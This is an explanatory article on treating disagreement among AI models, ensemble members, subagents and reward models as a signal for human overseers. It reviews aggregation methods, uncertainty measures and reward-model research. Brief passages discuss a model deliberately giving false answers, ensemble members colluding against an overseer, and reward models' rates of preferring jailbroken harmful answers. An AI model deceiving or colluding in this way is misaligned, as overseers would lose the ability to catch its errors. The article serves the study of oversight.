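# Disagreement among AI instances, ensemble members and subagents as an oversight signal

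## Why an overseer might watch for disagreement between AI systems

Developers often ask several AI models, or several copies of one model, the same question and combine the answers. Disagreement among the answers can be a sign that the question is hard, that it lies outside what the models learned or, more speculatively, that one model is deliberately giving a false answer. Many systems discard this information when they combine the answers.

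Suppose a programmer submits a change to a company's software and three copies of a model review it. Two approve it, but the third reports that the change lets a visitor reach customer records without logging in. A script counts the votes and shows the programmer only the word "approved", without the third copy's report.

An *instance* is a running copy of a model with its own context and conversation. The three instances are *members* of an *ensemble*, a group of models that receive the same input and whose outputs someone compares or combines. Counting votes is a form of *aggregation*, which is any rule that turns several outputs into one. *Disagreement* is a measurable difference between outputs for the same question or decision, here two votes against one. The *overseer* is the person or trusted process that checks AI outputs and can stop or correct them. The programmer should fill that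 role, but the script removed the split vote, the only fact that would have made her look again.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a code review tool called Bugbot in July 2025. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the tool ran eight parallel passes over the same change, each with the changed lines in a different order so that the model would reason differently. The software then grouped similar findings and dropped any bug that only one pass had found. Bugs that several passes found independently were more likely to be real, and the vote was one of the most effective early improvements. But programmers never saw a real bug if only one pass had caught it. Cursor has since replaced the fixed passes with an agent that decides which parts of the code to investigate further.

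Other systems divide the work. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven reviewers with separate instructions for areas such as security, performance and documentation. These are *subagents*, instances that each do part of a task for another AI agent and report back to it. The coordinating agent acts as *judge*, the person or model that decides between answers or scores them. It merges duplicates, drops findings that it rates as speculative or false, and posts one comment. A critical finding blocks the change, but an otherwise clean change with a single warning is still approved with comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the company's own tool, which also filters findings from a team of agents but leaves approval to a person.

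In Cloudflare's design, the disagreement worth watching occurs when a subagent reports a problem and the coordinator dismisses it. The posted comment gives only the coordinator's view. If the security reviewer raises a warning and the documentation reviewer doesn't, they aren't disagreeing, because they check for different things.

### Four conditions

The argument for watching disagreement depends on four conditions, and all of them have to hold:

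1. The members differ in their errors or in their aims.
2. The difference shows in their outputs.
3. Someone sees the outputs before aggregation merges them.
4. That person can act on what they see.

An ensemble, a debate or a discussion among agents can fail at any of these points, and the failure is often hard to notice from outside.

A mistake that every ensemble member makes produces no disagreement, and members that make different mistakes may be getting harder to find. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more capable models' mistakes overlapped more.

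Members can also have doubts that don't show in their final answers. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examines a triage system in which two agents rate how serious a case is. A cautious override removes 92.8% of the underratings that occur when the agents disagree, but it cannot help when both return "Normal". For unanimous cases, the system therefore also checks how spread out the underlying prediction is, instead of relying on the label alone. On the test data, this check caught every dangerous underrating among the unanimous cases, but it flagged 5,590 of the 25,642 cases, more than a fifth, for extra checking.

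When the outputs differ, a majority vote keeps only the winning answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) contrasts this with a user who sees every verdict but does not know the right answer. This user has more information than the vote preserves, but still has to work out what a split means.

Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often ideal advisers would split on a yes-or-no question. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers land on each side in about 61% of cases. An overseer who halted work at every split would nearly always do so when the majority was right. The size of the split matters more. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 93.8% of cases overall but in 84.5%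 when the vote is eight to six. A narrow vote is therefore a reason to check the majority's answer, but a poor reason to reverse it, because the majority is still probably right.

### Query by committee

Using disagreement to decide when to consult someone is an older idea than language models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a method for learning a good rule from as few labelled examples as possible. The method trains a committee of models on the same examples, then looks for an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative. After a teacher labels that input, the method adds it to the training set and trains the committee again.

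A guessing game shows why this works. The teacher holds a hidden number between 0 and 1, and for any number the learner picks, the teacher says whether the hidden number is higher or lower. If the learner picks at random, most questions soon fall outside the range still in doubt, so the answers add no information. The learner can instead use a committee whose members each hold a guess drawn at random from the remaining range, and ask about a number that splits them evenly. That number tends to lie near the middle of the range, so the answer rules out about half of it. Seung and colleagues showed that error falls exponentially with the number of questions chosen this way, and much more slowly with random ones.

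They proved this for toy models, and left open whether it holds more widely. They also assumed that at least one possible setting of the models matches the teacher perfectly. Agreement is then safe, because if every rule consistent with the examples gives the same answer, the correct rule gives it too. An ensemble of modern models offers no such guarantee, since all its members may have learned something false. An overseer would also use disagreement to decide which outputs to distrust, whereas in query by committee it is used to decide when to ask for help, so that the models learn faster.

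### How members come to differ

Members of an ensemble can differ in random sampling, training run, developer or assigned role, and disagreement means something different in each case.

The easiest way to get different answers is to sample the same model repeatedly. A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random, according to probabilities it computes, so two instances can answer the same prompt differently even though they have learned the same things. Repeated sampling therefore measures how consistently one model gives the same answer. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) write that the main weakness of resampling is that the model may return the same mistake every time.

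When a developer trains several models on the same data from different random starting values, the models end up with different internal weights. The spread in their answers is a common measure of what they do not know, but Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this measure can be too small or too large. Under one kind of training, the models converge on the same prediction even though the real uncertainty has not changed. Under another, the spread reflects the size of the random starting values, which the developer chose.

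Models from different developers differ more widely in their data, design choices and later training. Hamidieh and colleagues used five models of similar size from five developers because slightly altered copies of one model would have stayed too close to it. Among the 5% of answers on which a model varied least between samples, the other models disagreed markedly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

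*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives an example of one model's error surprising another. Asked when the United States entered the Second World War, a Llama model from Meta confidently answered "1942". The right year is 1941, and a Qwen model from Alibaba gave "1942" a low probability when it read the answer. The paper tested this kind of surprise on a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the second model's surprise was higher for the wrong one about 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong one 59% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second model's surprise was the better signal, but it was still often wrong, and the experiment used only small models.

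Designers can also create differences between agents on purpose by assigning them roles. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, had five instances of one model moderate online posts, each with instructions to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. These agents can disagree about whether to keep a post without any of them being mistaken, because the post may set one value against another. Across 600 posts, human annotators also disagreed most about the cases in which the agents reasoned alike but reached different decisions. This check is preliminary and covers a single collection of posts, but it suggests that an overseer who treats every disagreement as an error will misread some of them. The five instances also share any false beliefs the underlying model has, and different instructions may not reveal them.

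### What disagreement may reveal

Researchers divide uncertainty into two types. *Aleatoric uncertainty* lies in the question or the data and remains however much a model learns. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses the example of a gambler who must choose between roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works. Watching a wheel for long enough would reduce the epistemic uncertainty by showing whether the wheel favours certain numbers, but the next spin of a fair wheel would stay just as unpredictable.

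The difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty affects what an overseer should do next. More information or a better-informed expert can settle epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty calls for a decision that allows for bad luck. Hamidieh and colleagues treat variation between samples from one model as aleatoric, and the additional variation between models as epistemic. This is a useful working rule, but the boundary depends on the choice of model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can capture structure that a simpler one leaves as noise. *Position* (2025) similarly says that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is blurred for language-model agents.

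An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike the data a model was trained on, such as a nighttime photograph given to a model trained only on daytime ones. To detect such inputs, an ensemble needs members that agree when the training data determine the answer and disagree when they don't. Models from separate training runs can behave this way. Repeated samples from one model are less suited to this because they come from the same weights and may all make the same mistake.

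Young uses a small example to show why such inputs also complicate the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. The label in a second region depends on a hidden fact that can't be learned from the first. One example from the second region would remove the uncertainty, but a million more from the first would not reduce it. "More data" in the definition therefore has to mean data of the right kind. This gives an overseer a reason to send an unfamiliar case to someone who knows that kind of case rather than wait for a model with more of the same training.

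An ensemble can expose a deliberate falsehood only if one of its members can tell the answer is false and has no reason to support it. A model that gives a false answer on purpose may be certain of the true one, so further samples from it can repeat the falsehood consistently. Another training run with the same data and objective might produce a model with the same reason to deceive. A model from another developer, or one trained towards a different objective, is more likely to expose the falsehood than a copy of the first. Even then, the members might coordinate against the overseer, which is called *collusion*.

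The evidence for this use is much weaker than the evidence on uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues, and Gorbett and Jana, tested whether disagreement identifies incorrect answers, but their scores do not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones. If a second model disputes a deceptive answer, the overseer learns that the answer needs checking, but has to investigate separately to find out why the first model gave it.

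## What is lost when several outputs are merged into one

An overseer can investigate a disagreement only if some trace of it remains after the outputs are merged. The five common merging rules preserve different amounts of what the members produced.

| Merging rule | What goes in | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | Each member's probability for every possible answer | One probability per answer |
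| Majority vote | Each member's preferred answer | The winning answer, plus the margin if the system reports it |
| Averaging weights | The internal weights of every member | One new model with a single prediction |
| Distillation | The members' average predictions on many inputs | One model that imitates the average |
| A lead agent's summary | Subagents' reports, often already shortened | Whatever the lead agent writes down |

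### Averaging probabilities

Suppose two models each estimate the probability that a software change is safe. The average is 50% if both estimate 50%, but also if one estimates 100% and the other 0%. An overseer who sees only the average can't tell whether both models are unsure or whether they are certain and contradict each other.

*Entropy* helps to separate these cases. It measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. To calculate it, multiply each probability by its base-2 logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin toss, and a certain prediction has an entropy of 0. For an ensemble of M members:

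entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the M members + mutual information

The mutual information measures the disagreement among the members. It is how much someone would learn about the predicted answer by finding out which member made the prediction, and it is zero if all the members give the same probabilities.

| Two members' probabilities of "safe" | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
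|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The two quantities sum to the entropy of the averaged prediction for any ensemble, but Young's proofs show that this interpretation doesn't hold for every ensemble.

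*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) uses an alternative to entropy for distinguishing members' uncertainty from disagreement between them. It takes the highest probability that any member gives to each possible answer and adds these up. Two members that are each split 50/50 between the same two answers score 1, while two that are certain of different answers score 2, so the score roughly counts the different answers the ensemble has given.

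Averaging sometimes loses little because the members hardly differ. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) explain in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that two networks with very different weights can still give the same output for every input, and that members are harder to keep apart when the networks are larger. Rubinstein and colleagues showed mildly corrupted photographs to an ordinary ensemble of five, whose members together gave an average of 1.09 different answers per photograph. The members shared all but their last two layers, which limited how far they could diverge.

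### Voting and averaging weights

A majority vote discards information about how confident each member is. If two reviewers put the probability that a change is safe at 51% and a third puts it at 1%, the change passes by two votes to one. Averaging their probabilities gives 34%, which would lead to rejection.

The vote also discards the members' reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examines mathematics problems on which most agents were wrong but a minority was right. Majority voting scores 0% on these by definition. An auditing system that checked the evidence where the agents' solutions diverged found the right answer to 65% of such problems in a school-level set and 82% in a competition set. Solving the problem again from scratch was less reliable.

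These figures show that the minority's reasoning contained information worth keeping. They don't show how often an overseer should overrule a majority, because the researchers used the answer key to select problems the majority got wrong.

A developer can merge several models of the same design before anyone asks them a question, by averaging their weights, the corresponding numbers inside each model. The resulting single model, known as a *model soup*, takes no more compute to run than one member. But the members never produce separate answers for an overseer to see. To get those answers, she would need the developer to have kept the original models and to run them again.

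### Distillation, with and without the spread

Running a hundred models for every question takes a lot of computation. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction, then runs only that model. This model is nearly as accurate as the ensemble, but, as with the average, readers can't tell from a 50/50 output whether the members were unsure or divided.

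Malinin and colleagues proposed *ensemble distribution distillation*, which trains one model to reproduce the spread as well. It works as follows:

1. The developer runs every member on the training inputs and stores each prediction separately instead of averaging them.
2. The new model outputs the settings of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a mathematical description of which sets of probabilities are likely and how widely they vary.
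3. Training adjusts the new model until its distribution gives a high likelihood to the predictions that the members actually made.

With two possible answers, the model outputs two positive numbers. If both are 50, the distribution describes ensemble members that cluster around 50/50, whereas if both are 0.1, it describes members that mostly sit near 100/0 or 0/100. The average is 50/50 in both cases, but the size of the numbers distinguishes the two. The entropy calculation used on the ensemble then also works on the single model.

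One test of this used an ensemble of 100 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Single models misclassified 8.0% of the pictures on average, and the ensemble misclassified 6.2%. Ordinary distillation raised the error to 6.7% and distribution distillation raised it to 7.3%, so keeping the spread reduced accuracy somewhat here. On two harder collections, distribution distillation was slightly more accurate than ordinary distillation. It was also generally better at detecting misclassified and unfamiliar images.

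The copy was least faithful to the ensemble on unfamiliar inputs, where an overseer would most want it to be accurate. In a test on artificial data, the single model wrongly showed little disagreement far from its training examples. The researchers corrected this by recording the ensemble's predictions on extra inputs from outside the familiar region, but a developer can do this only for the kinds of unfamiliar input she anticipates. On images, the model tended to exaggerate the ensemble's uncertainty, probably because a Dirichlet distribution was too simple to represent the members' actual pattern of answers.

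Even so, the experiment shows that a merged model can preserve much of the members' disagreement if it is trained to do so. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extended the method from categories to numerical predictions, and *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) adapted it to problems with many possible answers.

### A lead agent's summary

When subagents report to a lead agent, the lead agent summarizes their reports, with no formula for what to keep. It may mention a dissenting report, soften it or leave it out.

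Information can disappear before the lead agent starts writing. *Context Cartography* (2026) examines an architecture in which each subagent filters its findings and returns a condensed version. The user can't set how much the subagent cuts. The condensed reports are then placed together in the lead agent's context, with no explicit procedure for combining them. If a subagent's report omits uncertainty about its findings, the lead agent can't pass that uncertainty on.

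Some designs let the lead agent see all the disagreement but still return one answer. In *ODSA* (2026), a lead agent sends the same problem to several fresh instances of one model and sees their solutions as a numbered list. It can ask for comparisons or further attempts before it accepts one solution. The answer is always one instance's solution, so the lead agent does not blend incompatible ones. But someone who receives only that answer can't tell whether the other instances reached it too.

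*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified coordination failures in 1,702 records of agents working together. In 219 of these, about one in eight, the final summary or selection produced the wrong answer despite useful signals from the agents. All 1,702 records contain failures, so this share doesn't show how often a typical system makes this mistake. Dissent can also fade earlier, while the agents are still talking to each other.

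Developers can train a lead agent to combine subagents' reports better, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no method in its survey that explicitly models how uncertain each subagent's claims are. The two methods it discusses for combining reports both rely on a language model's summary, which the paper calls "lossy and uncalibrated".

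### One reward model for many people

Developers also merge the judgements of the people who help to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers as people would. They then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The usual reward model gives each answer a single score. Under the *Bradley–Terry* formula, if answers a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the probability that someone prefers a is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). If people split evenly between the two answers, the model gives both the same score, whether those people have strong opposing views or barely care.

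*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens to *hidden context* when preferences are reduced to a single score. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not see. One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which does the most harm to the students who need it.

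Suppose, for example, that reading about the grant leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 20 points. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the reward model gives that option the higher score.

Bradley–Terry training provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This score doesn't fully account for how much each person stands to gain or lose. No method can always recover the average benefit from people's comparisons, because people report which answer they prefer but not by how much.

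Their alternative, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. One version gives an average score and a variance, which measures the spread around it. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. In both, an answer that some people value highly and others reject gets a wide spread of scores. If people do differ, this spread remains even with unlimited data, so it isn't epistemic uncertainty.

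The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless. They combined the two sets without telling the reward model which instruction each person had followed, then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. For the average-and-variance version, this fell from 89% with only the helpfulness data and 77% with only the harmlessness data to 53% with both, so the method had detected the conflict between the two instructions without labels.

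They also tested *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
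| List of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating the spread did not help by itself. When the researchers ranked answers by their average scores, both new versions preferred harmful answers more often than the single-score model did. The improvement came from ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which removed the advantage of answers that were helpful but harmful. The researchers measured the preferences of reward models from 2023 and did not train chatbots with them.

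### What later reward models kept

An average and a variance describe scores with a single peak, so they represent two opposing camps poorly. Later work addressed this weakness. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at repeated ratings of the same answers on a five-point scale and found that 28% of answers had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters. They built a reward model that draws many possible scores for each answer and can show several clusters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also allows more than one peak.

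Wang and colleagues' model produced separate clusters of scores for 63% of the answers that people had rated both high and low, but also for 38% of the answers on which ratings differed by at most one point. A split in its scores is therefore weak evidence that people disagree about an answer. The spread of scores was more useful for deciding when to trust the model. In one test of helpfulness, the model chose the better of two answers 80.8% of the time. When the researchers set aside the 30% of cases in which its scores for the two answers overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1%.

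Comparisons alone also don't determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the raw spread is hard to interpret or compare between models. The paper fixes the scale by adding two rough labels to each answer, such as whether it is better than "bad" and whether it reaches "good".

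Some information disappears even earlier, when developers collect the choices. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a question on which anonymous people split 50/50. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Everyone chooses more or less at random.
- Half the people firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form makes them choose.

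No analysis of the anonymous choices can distinguish these cases, however many people answer. Asking the same people again would reveal firm camps, because people in those camps would repeat their choices while the others would change theirs half the time. Letting people abstain would reveal the third case. A developer who wants to know what a split means therefore has to collect more than one forced choice per person, though Saravanan and colleagues checked their proofs only on simulated data.

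Even if the reward model preserves the split, the developer must still decide what the chatbot should say. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models whose votes match people's. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it. Each reward model is then used to train a separate chatbot. The developer can show users several chatbots' answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random in proportion to its reward model's weight. The reward models need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations could produce the same percentages.

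*AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, instead uses recorded context to choose among several scoring rules. The paper warns that fitting one reward to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. These methods still merge people's views if the developer uses them to select a single answer, a risk that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also raises.

### The case for merging

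Averages are often more accurate than individual members. On CIFAR-10, for example, averaging reduced the error rate from 8.0% to 6.2%. Rubinstein and colleagues found a larger gain on a set of photographs that are hard to classify. A single model was right 37.9% of the time, an average of 50 ordinary members 38.8%, and an average of 50 members trained to disagree on hard examples 50.6%. Much of the benefit came from differences between members, which the averaged output does not show.

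Many systems have to produce a single decision or answer. A company either releases a software change or holds it back, and a user who asks a simple question does not want to read eight answers. Showing every difference would also waste attention, since Sasahara and colleagues' calculation suggests that disagreements are common even when the majority is almost certainly right.

A system can merge outputs without discarding the disagreement among them. If it has already run the ensemble members to calculate an average, it can calculate the mutual information with little extra arithmetic. If it takes a vote, it can report the margin. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the lead agent for each part of a task returns a summary, a label for whether the matter is resolved, and references to the evidence. If it runs out of time, it also lists the remaining gaps.

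The reply is weaker for distillation and weight averaging, because their purpose is to avoid running the members. Distribution distillation is a partial solution, but it needs extra training and doesn't perfectly reproduce the spread of the members' outputs. A developer could also keep the original ensemble for cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

How much of the outputs to keep depends on what the overseer has to do next. She can use a margin or an entropy score to decide which cases to check, but not to work out what to check for. If the programmer had seen "approved, two to one", she would have had a reason to look at the change again. She would also have needed the third copy's report to find the fault quickly.

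## The spread of an ensemble as a warning sign

An entropy or diversity score helps an overseer only if it rises when the outputs are likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested whether this happens when ensembles receive unfamiliar inputs. They have also tested it with ensembles of reward models, where training pushes a language model towards answers the reward models overrate.

### How a deep ensemble works

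A *deep ensemble* is a group of neural networks with the same design, each trained separately on the same data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simpler way to measure uncertainty than the Bayesian methods that most researchers were then studying. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. The developer makes several copies of a network and gives each copy different random starting weights.
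2. She trains each copy on the full training set, shuffled into a different order. The training uses a *proper scoring rule*, a measure of error that is lowest on average when a model gives the true probabilities.
3. For each new input, she runs every copy and averages the predictions. The differences between the predictions are the ensemble's spread.

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) use 100 positions along a line, only some of them labelled, to illustrate how the spread can vary. Every network fits the labelled positions perfectly, so they all agree there. Between those positions, the data don't determine the answer, and ordinary networks make different predictions.

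An out-of-distribution input should resemble one of these gaps. The members have no training examples there to make them agree, so their different random starting weights should lead them to different answers. But researchers had mostly demonstrated this on simple artificial data, and photographs are far more complicated than positions on a line.

### Unfamiliar photographs

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the idea with five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained the copies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The familiar images came from 200 ImageNet categories, and the unfamiliar ones came from nine other collections, including wildlife, textures, medical images of the colon and random noise.

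They compared several scores for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For each score, they set a cut-off that classified 95% of one group correctly, then measured what share of the other group it misclassified. The table gives this share, averaged over the nine collections.

| Score | Misclassified (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One network: entropy | 62.1% |
| Ensemble: entropy of the average prediction | 58.0% |
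| Ensemble: average entropy of the members | 57.5% |
| Ensemble: mutual information | 78.8% |
| One network: energy | 47.7% |
| Ensemble: average energy | 43.4% |

Mutual information, the part of the entropy that measures disagreement, did worse than the entropy of a single network. It misclassified 90% of the wildlife photographs, compared with 59% for the single network's entropy. The best-performing score was *energy*, which uses the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities.

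Disagreement performed badly because each member was already unsure about the unfamiliar images, and mutual information, which measures disagreement, is large only when members are confident of different answers. An overseer who watched only disagreement would miss the uncertainty in each member's prediction.

The ensemble still outperformed the single network on most scores. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each member as a separate detector of unfamiliar images. The detectors make different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels out some of those mistakes. On this account, diversity makes the average more accurate even though it isn't a good warning sign itself.

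The one exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained network classifies them confidently. On these images, mutual information was the best score, probably because the members were confident enough to disagree strongly. Disagreement may therefore be most useful when a single model's confidence is misleading.

Later results are more favourable to ensembles. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), mutual information distinguished familiar images (CIFAR-10) from unfamiliar ones more reliably than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty. One of the other measures used only each member's top answer, so it was zero whenever those answers matched, however much the members' probabilities differed. The experiment compared measures of disagreement with each other, so it does not contradict the finding that one network's entropy can do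 better.

*probly* (2026) comes closer to contradicting it. It also used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet, and the epistemic uncertainty of a deep ensemble was clearly better than a single-network baseline at detecting unfamiliar images. The results may differ because of the choice of unfamiliar images and the score used for the single network. A developer therefore has to test an ensemble's spread on the kinds of unfamiliar input she expects before relying on it as a warning sign in her own system.

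*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more basic objection. As the training data grow, fewer settings of a model remain consistent with them, so epistemic uncertainty about the right settings shrinks. If the copies of a classifier were trained on an enormous number of cats and dogs, they might all come to give the same answer for a truck, though the truck would be as unfamiliar as before. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would then fail to detect the truck.

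The spread can also reflect the size of the random starting weights. Young calculates that in a simple model where the data leave part of the answer undetermined, doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance between members. So a threshold that works for one ensemble may not work for another with different training settings.

### Why members often agree

Members that disagree more might provide a clearer signal, but they can also make the ensemble less accurate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, use this equation to study the trade-off:

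ensemble's loss = average loss of its members − diversity

*Loss* measures error, and diversity is zero only when all the members make the same prediction. Making the members more diverse therefore helps only if their own errors don't increase by more than diversity does.

The researchers trained 574 ensembles of three or four image classifiers. They used four training terms to push the members' predictions apart or pull them together, then compared the results with ordinary ensembles.

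| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed apart | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 ensembles got worse |
| Pulled together | 56% of 82 ensembles got worse | 74% of 149 ensembles did as well or better |

On the full ImageNet collection, the strongest push towards diversity reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

Large networks are already confident and correct about most images. If every member gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the members can differ more only if at least one becomes less sure of that answer. Abe and colleagues found that their training increased disagreement mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Much of this extra disagreement would give an overseer false alarms.

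They also built more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks. When the individual networks performed equally well, mixing different designs usually worked slightly better than using copies of one design. Choosing stronger networks helped much more, even though stronger networks disagreed less. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes also overlapped more as the models became more capable. A developer who selects members only for accuracy may therefore get an ensemble whose members rarely disagree.

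These experiments measured accuracy and loss, not how well the ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs. A developer might reasonably accept a less accurate ensemble that detects such inputs better, particularly if another model makes the decisions.

Vieira and colleagues found even less disagreement in *graph neural networks*, which process linked data such as road maps and molecules. Each layer combines information about an item with information about its neighbours. Across eight datasets, the researchers compared single networks with ensembles of five networks that differed only in their random starts and training order.

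One study measured how much more probability an ensemble gave to the correct answers than a single network did. Earlier research on images had found gains of about 20%. On graph classification tasks, the gain was below 1%. When the networks predicted numbers, the gain was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Ensembles of ten networks gave nearly identical results, and the gain stayed below 3% when the test data differed from the training data.

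The ensemble was much too confident when estimating traffic speeds, and its uncertainty stayed low almost everywhere. Its average error was 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a baseline that made the same prediction for every road. But on a score that also penalizes misplaced confidence, where lower is better, the ensemble got 2.39 and the baseline got 1.37. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grew with distance from the measured roads, scored 0.98.

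Vieira and colleagues call this lack of disagreement *epistemic collapse*. The members made nearly the same predictions but did not have the same weights, since a network made by averaging their weights generally performed worse than a single member.

The explanation is that graph networks smooth their predictions across neighbours. If a network fits the labels and its predictions change little from one item to the next, it has little freedom to differ from other networks elsewhere. When the members fit the labels exactly, the researchers prove that:

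total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ is a limit on how much predictions vary between neighbouring items, E is the least variation needed to fit the labels, and λ measures how well the graph connects unlabelled items to labelled ones. Smoothing tends to keep ρ close to E, so ensemble members can't disagree much. The proof does not fully explain the results, because it leaves out which of the possible networks training produces. A Bayesian version of the graph network gave better uncertainty estimates on the traffic task, with a score of 1.32.

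Epistemic uncertainty also collapses outside graphs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) examines networks that label every pixel. In nearly all of them, epistemic uncertainty was far smaller than aleatoric uncertainty, although the collapse was less severe for ensembles. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes the same collapse as common when networks get larger.

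### Training members to disagree

A developer can also train the members to disagree on unlabelled inputs. Suppose all the labelled photographs of cows show them on grass. One network could recognize the animal and another the grass, and both would fit the labels. They would then disagree about a photograph of a cow on a beach.

A method called *Agree to Disagree* encourages such differences. Every member learns to give the right answers for labelled images, but each pair of members receives a penalty for agreeing on separate, unlabelled ones:

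penalty = −log[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

p is the probability that one member assigns to its preferred answer, and q is the probability that the other member assigns to it. The expression in brackets is the chance that exactly one of them would choose that answer if each picked at random according to its probabilities. The penalty is 1.71 if both probabilities are 90%, and 0.20 if one is 90% and the other 10%.

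This method needs a suitable set of unlabelled images. It also compares every pair of members, so the cost rises with the square of the ensemble's size. Rubinstein and colleagues developed *scalable ensemble diversification* to avoid both problems. It uses difficult training images in place of the unlabelled ones and works as follows:

1. The developer starts with an existing image classifier and fixes all but its last two layers. Each member gets its own version of those two layers.
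2. For each batch of labelled images, the software calculates how far each member's predictions are from the right labels.
3. It gives each image a weight, which is the ensemble's error on that image divided by the square of the average error in the batch. Difficult images therefore receive more weight. Early in training the average error is high, so the weights are generally low until the ensemble has learned enough to identify difficult images.
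4. It chooses two members at random and calculates their penalty for agreeing on each image, multiplied by the image's weight.
5. It adjusts the members to reduce both their errors and the penalty, then repeats the process with the next batch.

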